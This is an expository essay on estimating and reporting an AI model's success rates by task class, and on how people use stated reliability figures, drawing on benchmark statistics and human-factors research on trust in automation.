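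ADeLe's ratings work better than such labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get a question right. Its discrimination was 0.84 on average over 15 models, against 0.5 for a prediction based only on average accuracy. It fell to 0.81 on kinds of task the program had not seen and to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Most of that last drop came from reasoning models, the more advanced kind. Zhou and colleagues think the test set covered too few combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions.

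Microsoft gives the method's predictive accuracy as about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. This may loosely restate the preprint's discrimination score of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 percent accurate.

One of the 18 scales measures volume, or how much work a task involves. An assistant that gets 97 percent of single sums right will get ten in a row right only about 74 percent of the time. It may therefore be better to group tasks that total bank statements by the number of entries than by the subject of the document.

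Users won't rate their own requests on 18 scales, but software could do it for them and show a predicted chance of success for each request instead of a table. This would estimate local reliability from outside the assistant. ADeLe's weaker results on new benchmarks are the better guide to how accurate those predictions would be for unfamiliar requests.

### How many tests a class needs

If $p$ is the success rate and $m$ is the margin of error at 95 percent confidence, the number of tests needed is about

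$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

At 90 percent accuracy, 100 tests give a margin of error of about 6 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes 865 tests. Of the three classes in the earlier example, the least accurate needs the most tests to reach a 2-point margin. Calculations (54 percent) need about 2,390 tests, compared with about 1,160 for factual questions (86 percent) and 190 for rewriting (98 percent).

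Testing ten task classes 865 times each takes 8,650 tests. Measuring a separate rate for each of five wordings raises that to 43,250, and repeating this for a new version of the assistant every month takes more than half a million tests a year. A tester who wants only the average over wordings can give each task one wording at random, which keeps the total at 8,650 tests per version.

Many users also need less precision than this. Someone who should rely on the assistant only when it is right more than 80 percent of the time doesn't need to know whether it gets 52 or 56 percent of calculations right. A hundred tests would give a margin of 10 points, which is enough to rule calculations out. About 130 tests would show that a rate of 86 percent on factual questions is above the threshold. Users need many more tests when the rate is close to the threshold or the threshold is very high. Telling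 98 percent from 99 takes about 750.

Whether running a few hundred tests is practical depends on who marks them. A computer can check sums with little effort. The estimates supplied with the professional tasks in *Joules-to-GDP*'s new set give a median of 4 hours of expert work per task, and 865 tasks of that length would take one person nearly two years. This helps explain why such sets have few tasks per occupation. GDPval's public version has 220 tasks for 44 occupations, an average of five each. If a model matched the professional on four of five, its true rate in that occupation could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent.

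Keller and colleagues add a reason why published margins are often too small for a user's purposes. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A user's own requests belong at best to the larger population, so a class rate should be a generalized accuracy. If a tester runs each of $n$ questions $r$ times, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is

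$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{r}\right)$$

where $B$ is the variance between questions and $W$ is the variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, $B$ drops out, because the questions are fixed.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions five times each and is right 83 percent of the time, and a fifth of the total variance comes from differences between runs. The margin of error is then about 1.5 points for its accuracy on those 100 questions, but nearly 7 points for its accuracy on similar questions in general. More runs would barely reduce the larger margin; that would take more questions. NIST reports that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the questions tested) but not in generalized accuracy (on similar questions in general).

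The split between $B$ and $W$ also tests whether the questions in a class are about equally difficult. In a NIST example, a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table problem, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to the next. A class like that contains both reliably easy and reliably hard questions, so a tester should look for a way to divide it.

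### Borrowing information from other classes

A tester who has few results for history questions can learn something from results for geography. Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution instead of as unrelated numbers. In NIST's comparison, these models gave narrower intervals than plain averages. They also require more assumptions about the data, and a tester can check only some of them.

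The same principle works for classes, and a simplified version shows how. Suppose a provider divides factual questions into 20 subjects and runs 100 tests in each. The average is 86 percent, and the subjects' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The improved estimate for a subject is

$$g \times \text{its own score} + (1-g) \times \text{the average}, \qquad g = \frac{n}{n + p(1-p)/\tau^2}$$

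If $\tau$ is 4 points, using the results from the other subjects improves each subject's estimate as much as about 75 extra tests would, and the margin of error falls from 7 points to 5. The equivalent is about 300 extra tests if $\tau$ is 2 points, but only 12 if it is 10 points. The method therefore saves the most testing when the task classes hardly differ, which is also when separate rates are least useful.

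The correction can also hide the weakness that a user most needs to see. With $\tau$ at 4 points, a subject in which the assistant scored 70 percent gets an estimate of about 77. Most scores that low are partly due to bad luck, so the correction improves the table as a whole. But if the assistant really is that bad at one subject, the estimate is about 7 points too high. A provider can reduce this risk by printing the raw score next to the estimate and running more tests wherever the two are far apart.

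### Work that the tests leave out

Statistical methods can't help with a task class that nobody tests. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, mapped the 100 most common work tasks in an earlier set of Anthropic's usage data to six capabilities. Reviewing work, as in "check my report for tone and clarity", was relevant to 58.9 percent of this use, and putting data into a required format was less common. According to the University of Sydney's summary of the study, *What are people actually doing with AI?*, no existing benchmark tested either capability as of May 2025.

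Miller and Tang's six capabilities could not serve as task classes in their present form. A weighted average needs shares that add up to 100 percent, and theirs overlap, with technical assistance alone accounting for 65.1 percent of use. Miller and Tang also assigned the capabilities by judgment, after imagining a plausible request for each task.

Tests for agents have gaps as well. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports a comparison by Wang and colleagues of 43 benchmarks with American jobs. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of computer-based work activities. GDPval alone covered 47.8 percent, so the other 42 added less than nine percentage points. An activity counted as covered if it had one matching example, so these figures don't show whether any activity has the hundreds of tests that a usable rate requires.

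Much of the untested work has no agreed right answer. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude's most common outputs in conversations were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Two editors may disagree about whether a report is clear. Testers can work around this in several ways, but each changes what the rate means. GDPval's graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the result depends on how good the professional was. *Joules-to-GDP* lists requirements for each task, which gives a success rate, but only for the requirements listed. Sites where visitors vote for the better of two answers produce a ranking, but the winning answer can still be wrong.

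The Economic Index covers whatever people ask, and its samples are large. The 26,460 conversations about personal life would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point if they were independent. Claude's judgment of success is a larger source of uncertainty. If a judge wrongly marks a tenth of good results as failures and a tenth of bad results as successes, a true success rate of 90 percent comes out as 82 percent, however many conversations there are. Appel and colleagues checked their measures against a human researcher on a small set of conversations and claim only that the measures point in the right direction. Claude also sees only the conversation, so if a user accepts a confident answer with a wrong date, Claude may well count it as a success too.

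Usage data are more useful for identifying task classes than for estimating how reliable an assistant is in each one. A provider could use the data to see what users ask for and how often, then have people grade a few hundred examples from each class. Users would have to consent to having their conversations reviewed, or the provider would have to write similar tasks.

### Rates that expire

Pan and colleagues point out that evidence of a system's reliability stops applying when the system changes. Anthropic's 67 percent figure, for example, is based on data from the week before the company released Claude Opus 4.5, and the report came out two months later.

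The weights go out of date too. Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. It also found that personal use rose from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. If personal requests succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the rest, as in the comparison of personal life with software, the overall rate would rise by about 2.5 points every Saturday with no change in the assistant. Separate rates for each class are less affected by these shifts, which is one of the better practical arguments for them.

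Proponents can answer that retesting takes less work than the first test. Pan and colleagues would retest only the parts that a change affects, though with a new model that may be everything. Using the same tasks for both versions also reduces the number of tasks needed. If both versions are right about 90 percent of the time and their results differ on 5 percent of tasks, about 480 tasks are enough to estimate the change in accuracy to within 2 percentage points. Separate sets would need about 1,730 tasks each. But developers may train on tasks that stay in use.

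ADeLe requires running a new model through its test set once. Training the program that makes the predictions then takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues also found that a much smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same ability profiles. Monthly updates therefore look feasible for questions that a computer can mark, but a dated yearly rate may be the most that anyone will pay for when experts have to mark the work.

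### Who chooses the classes

A provider that defines its own task classes can hide poor performance on one kind of task without reporting any false figures. The assistant in the example gets 54 percent of calculations right. If the provider groups these with rewrites in a class called "work with documents" and tests nine rewrites for every calculation, the class scores 94 percent.

Chance variation in scores can also make a provider look better than it is if it reports only some task classes. If 20 classes all have a true success rate of 86 percent and each gets 100 tests, the best will typically score about 92 percent and the worst about 80. A provider that publishes only its five highest scores will seem especially reliable in those classes, even though it is equally reliable in all 20. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the features used to group tasks before looking at the results,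 where possible, and allowing for the number of comparisons.

Burnell and colleagues mainly recommend publishing the result on every question, so that an outsider could separate the calculations from the rest of "work with documents". Developers have had little reason to do this. Burnell and colleagues mention the effort of preparing the data and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems, and they hope journals and funders will require publication. The Santa Fe Institute quotes one of them, Melanie Mitchell, suggesting that AI products might eventually need regulatory approval as medical products do, since so much development happens in companies that journals can't compel.

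Independent testing is another possibility. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, begun in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that developers never see. Experts in a field can contribute their own tasks and receive a comparison of the leading models. An accountants' association could, in principle, define the class of calculations its members care about.

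Testers hide questions because developers can train on public ones, but this conflicts with the demand for openness. A tester could publish the score and labels for every question but withhold the wording until it retires the question. Outsiders could then regroup the results, though they would have to trust the labels until the wording was released.

### A sample report

Such a report for the three-class assistant might look like this. The numbers are invented but keep the averages of 98, 86 and 54 percent.

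| Task class | What counts as right | Tasks tested | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a text | Two editors find no change of meaning | 500 | 98% | 96–99% |
| Factual questions, settled facts | Matches a reference answer | 250 | 98% | 95–99% |
| Factual questions, facts that change | Matches an official source that day | 250 | 74% | 68–79% |
| Calculations, up to ten entries | Total is exact | 250 | 74% | 68–79% |
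| Calculations, more than ten entries | Total is exact | 250 | 34% | 28–40% |
| Reviewing a draft | No agreed standard | 0 | Not tested | – |

The provider would add the exact version of the assistant, the dates and language of the tests, who chose the classes and who marked the answers. It would also say how it picked the wordings, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. The last row matters because without it a reader might assume that the other figures cover a common use that has no figure of its own.

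The table needs 1,500 tasks, and only the rewrites need human judges for every result. For the user who mostly wants calculations, whose threshold is 80 percent, dividing the factual questions raises the gain from 0.18 to about 0.23 per task. Dividing the calculations makes no difference to this user, since both rates are below the threshold. It would help someone who loses 2 from an error instead of 4, which lowers the threshold to 67 percent. Based on the average of 54 percent, they would not have given the assistant any calculations, but with separate rates they can give it the short ones.

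## What people do with a stated reliability figure

A table of success rates helps only people who act on it. Someone who reads that an assistant gets 34 percent of long calculations right, but still trusts its total for a long bank statement, is no better off than someone who saw only an overall figure of 90 percent. Psychologists studied how operators use such information long before chatbots existed, and they have useful terms for the ways trust can go wrong.

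Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), separate three properties of a person's trust. Calibration is the match between how much the person trusts a system and how capable it is. (In the Princeton tests, "calibration" described an AI's confidence in itself.) Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a system's success rate rises from 54 to 98 percent between two conditions and a user's trust rises only from 80 to 85, the resolution is poor. Specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function of the system, or trusts the system at a particular moment, rather than trusting the whole system over the long run.

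Lee and See take the idea of resolution from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), who thought the usual problem with decision aids was that people failed to judge the conditions under which an aid did well or badly, rather than that they trusted it too much or too little.

The first user in the earlier example shows how trust can be calibrated and still be wrong almost everywhere. This user hears that the assistant is 90 percent reliable, which is correct for their mix of tasks, and expects 90 percent on everything. They then trust it 8 points too little on rewrites, 4 points too much on factual questions and 36 points too much on calculations. Weighted by the task mix, the errors cancel:

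$$0.6 \times (-8) + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 36 = 0$$

A single figure can improve the user's calibration, but it gives the user no reason to trust the assistant more on one task than on another. If the provider publishes a new figure every month, the user can at least adjust to changes in the assistant.

### Stated accuracy and experience

Many people need help matching their trust in an automated aid to its reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect a machine to be perfect and so give each error too much weight. The research review in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that operators who knew nothing about an aid's reliability formed unrealistic expectations, while those who had this information relied on the aid more appropriately.

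A stated figure doesn't always change behaviour. Schuler describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) in which participants ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was 75 percent reliable. The researchers told some of them that the aid was better or worse than it was. Over two or four days, these descriptions had no effect on how often people followed the aid.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people rely on it. Members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy that participants observed affected how often they switched to the model's prediction, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy.

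These findings are compatible if people start from a stated figure and revise it as they see how the aid performs. That is reasonable when they learn after every case whether the aid was right, because they will soon have better evidence than a figure from somebody else's test. Users of an assistant get little feedback, so they could keep believing an overly optimistic figure for much longer. The figure also matters more for work they haven't tried yet.

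### One figure against two

The most useful experiment for comparing a single figure with a breakdown comes from Schuler's thesis, which reanalyses data that Du and colleagues published in 2020. Sixty university students did the threat-detection and cursor tasks described earlier, and checking the images took time away from the cursor task. Each student did 50 trials with an aid that was 74 percent reliable and 50 with one that was 90 percent reliable.

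The less reliable aid was right 54 percent of the time when it raised an alarm and 92 percent of the time when it stayed silent. One group of 20 students was told only the overall success rate, another was told these two predictive values, and a third was told the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which the aid stayed silent. The table shows the results for the last 25 trials with this aid.

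| Information given | Silences checked | Alarms checked | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 49% | 68% | 265 |
| Predictive values | 14% | 74% | 278 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 64% | 65% | 256 |

Students who had only the overall rate checked half of the silences, although nearly all the silences were correct. Students who had predictive values mostly left the silences unchecked and checked the alarms, which were wrong almost half the time. Fourteen of the 20 students with predictive values followed nearly every silence without checking, compared with two of the 20 with only the overall rate. The predictive-value group's higher score came mainly from the cursor task, because they spent less time on needless checks. They were no less accurate at finding threats.

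The group given the hit rate (87 percent) and the correct rejection rate (69 percent) also had two numbers, and it scored lowest. To work out from these rates that 54 percent of alarms were correct, students had to apply Bayes' theorem in the middle of a task, using the share of images that contained a threat. That share was 30 percent, but the students had to estimate it for themselves.

Doctors have the same difficulty. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The physicians worked out the right answer in 10 percent of cases when the information was given as probabilities, and in 46 percent when it was given as counts of patients. Most readers can therefore get the wrong number from a breakdown that is correct and complete.

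For assistants, this favours rates for the tasks that users bring ("right on 34 of 100 long calculations") over rates for categories that only a tester would recognise. But a breakdown of rates by class was easier to use in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use. The experiment had two classes, and the aid showed which one applied by sounding an alarm or staying silent. Someone with a six-row table has to remember it exists, find the right row and notice when a request contains two kinds of work.

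Practice can also make up for missing information. In a second experiment, Schuler doubled the number of trials and compared students who had predictive values, as percentages or frequencies, with students who had no figures. The informed students adapted slightly faster, but feedback after every trial let the others perform about as well.

People seem to be fairly good at learning how far to trust a system's alarms and its silences. Across the 22 studies in Schuler's meta-analysis, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by 7.4 points for every 10-point rise in the share that were correct. The equivalent rise for silences was 8.9 points. Adjusting to alarms and silences separately is a simple form of functional specificity. Most of these experiments gave people dozens of similar cases, but a user may not bring an assistant that many of any one kind in a year.

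The meta-analysis also found that people checked more alarms than they followed blindly when fewer than about 70 percent of alarms were correct. For silences, the threshold was nearer 60 percent. The 70 percent figure resembles the crossover point from research on automation, and Schuler takes it as a sign that people check when they should. However, the data on checking come from only three articles on alarms and two on silences, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

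### Telling operators about the conditions

Two other experiments gave people more specific information than an overall rate, with different results. Wang and colleagues (2009), whose work Schuler also reviews, studied an aid that helped soldiers tell friends from enemies. Its "friend" verdicts were always correct, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. Participants who learned how often the "unknown" verdict was correct relied on the aid more appropriately than those who didn't. An overall success rate would have combined the "friend" verdicts, which needed no checking, with the "unknown" verdicts, which did.

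In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used nearly the same flight simulation as the complacency experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues. They told participants about the automation's reliability and compared them with people in an earlier study who had not been told. Schuler describes the information as a hit rate and reports that it did not improve performance. Other researchers cite Bagheri and Jamieson's study as evidence that people are more likely to become complacent when they get no explanation of how an aid behaves.

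Both accounts could be right, since an explanation may change where people look without helping them detect more failures. In any case, a comparison with participants from an earlier study is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. The experiment is a better reason to test such information before relying on it than to present it in any particular way.

Lee and See distinguish information about an automated system's performance (how well it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that depends on only one of these can be fragile, which may be why an explanation can help where a success rate doesn't. A success rate for calculations is performance information about the calculations tested. Somebody who also knows that the assistant tends to lose track of long lists can guess that it will struggle with a long inventory,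 even if nobody has tested it on inventories.

### From one task to the next

Without a table or an explanation, people have to guess how well a model will do from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly, collecting about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

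People's guesses followed consistent patterns that the models' successes often did not match. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. This happened because a weak model fails early and people stop using it, whereas a strong model gets a difficult question right, so people trust it with something that seems easier, and it sometimes fails there. GPT-4 is now an old model, but better ones will fix the problem only if their remaining failures become easier to foresee or too rare to matter.

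People seem to guess how well an AI will do a task largely from how hard the task is for people. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people infer too much from an AI's failure at something a person would find easy, or its success at something a person would find hard. Someone might see an assistant miscount the letters in a word and conclude that it is incompetent, or see it solve an olympiad problem and conclude that it can prepare a tax return, but neither conclusion follows.

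Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers were less like what a person might have said. These answers reduced people's trust and their willingness to use the chatbot again, even though they were no more informative about how good it was than the other unhelpful answers.

A single reliability figure could help a parent who has seen one absurd answer and is about to give up on a useful chatbot. The parent would learn from an accurate figure of 90 percent that the absurd answer was unusual. The same figure could harm someone who trusts the assistant too much after watching it solve an olympiad problem. That person would take 90 percent as confirmation that they can rely on its work on a tax return.

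### Describing where a system fails

A breakdown can be given in words instead of a table. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. They tested this with 225 participants on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

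The descriptions could make people and the AI more accurate together, both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. Even a description that looks like a warning can have the second effect. A user who knows that an assistant is weak at long calculations, for example, also has some reason to stop rereading every email it rewrites.

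These were classification tasks in which the researchers knew the AI's weak spots and each case clearly did or didn't belong to one of them. For an open-ended assistant, somebody first has to find the weak spots, and there may be far more than a person can remember. A provider could describe each weak spot only when it is relevant, for example in a note beside the answer when someone asks for the total of forty entries. Software would then have to recognise such requests, and if it missed one, a user who had come to expect a note might be reassured by its absence.

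The kind of information people receive also matters, as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports. A percentage beside each answer is not necessarily more useful than an explanation of the basis for that answer.

### Noticing a decline

When an assistant becomes less reliable than its published figure, users could in principle notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large a drop in reliability has to be before people report it.

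Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually across 60 cases. They then worked through 100 more, checking each verdict, and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become worse. The aid started at 75 or 90 percent reliability and either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning.

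Tan and colleagues used the button presses to estimate how many points the aid had to lose before the chance of a report reached 50 percent.

| Cases monitored | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The values above 10 points are extrapolations, since no aid in the experiment lost more than that. The difference between the two starting levels is statistically clear only from 80 cases on, when people needed to see a larger drop in the aid that had started at 90 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people put early errors down to chance.

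People were readier to report a decline when the aid was already making many errors. The fitted curve implies that, when there had been no decline, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of reporting one within 100 cases with the 75 percent aid, compared with about 9 percent with the 90 percent aid. A small real drop in the 75 percent aid's reliability was therefore enough to bring the chance of a report to half, so its lower threshold doesn't mean that people judged that aid more accurately.

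The participants did about as well as careful people could with the evidence in a hundred cases. If errors occur at random, an aid at 90 percent makes about 10 errors in 100 cases and one at 85 percent makes about 15. Someone who counted errors and reported a decline at 13 or more would catch the drop about 75 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm about 20 percent of the time when there was no drop. The fitted curve for the 90 percent aid gives a typical participant about a 55 percent chance of catching the 5-point drop, with far fewer false alarms.

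An assistant's user has less evidence than the participants had, who knew that a decline was possible, watched for it and checked every verdict. A user who makes 20 requests a day and checks one answer in ten needs 50 working days to check 100 answers. By then the provider may have changed the model again.

A decline in a single task class is even harder to notice. If the assistant's success on calculations fell from 54 to 34 percent, the first user would see only about two more errors per 100 requests, because calculations are a tenth of their work.

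People do respond to large drops in reliability. Schuler reviews a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid for identifying vessels switched between 95 and 55 percent reliability. People adjusted their use of the aid in both directions, but they cut it more after a fall than they raised it after an improvement. Users may therefore abandon an assistant after a dramatic failure and still miss a gradual decline that does them more harm.

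Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that people can see scattered errors as a trend. An assistant's provider can collect this evidence much more easily than users can, by retesting each version. A separate figure for calculations would then show the 20-point fall that the first user could barely see.

### One cautious number

Providers could replace tables with a single figure set deliberately low, such as the success rate on the assistant's weakest task class. People overlook tables, and the students with hit rates did worse with two numbers than others did with one. A single low figure might make everyone careful without requiring them to find the right row.

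The earlier payoffs, with their threshold of 80 percent, make it possible to compare the two policies. With a figure of 54 percent, both users would leave the assistant alone and get 0 per task. With the three-class table, the user who mostly wants calculations gets 0.18 if they follow it. If they ignore it and rely on the assistant for everything, they lose 0.60. When a share $m$ of such users ignore the table, its average value to them is

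$$0.18(1-m) - 0.60m$$

This is above zero only if $m$ is less than about 23 percent, so if a quarter of these users skipped the table, they would be safer as a group with the cautious number.

A user who mostly wants rewrites is worse off with the cautious number. They would gain 0.63 per task by following the table and 0.50 even by ignoring it, but the low figure leads them to forgo either gain. With equal numbers of each kind of user, the table is better on average unless about 89 percent of users ignore it. The case for one cautious number is strongest where most users do risky work, or where mistakes do much more harm than in this example. A hospital might prefer it for advice on drug doses, but a publisher that uses an assistant to tidy prose would lose most of the benefit.

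This comparison also assumes that people act on the cautious number. The warehouse participants didn't respond to statements that made their aid sound worse than it was, and an assistant's users may see it succeed at rewriting day after day. Once they conclude that the provider always exaggerates the risk, they no longer treat the number as a warning about the calculation.

How much harm that does may depend on whether people can check the answers. In a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), also covered in Schuler's review, participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were often false. They ignored many of the alarms when they couldn't check them, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took extra effort. A user who sees a low reliability figure may quickly check the answer if they can open its source, but if the answer summarizes a report they have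 no time to read, they can only accept the summary or do without it.
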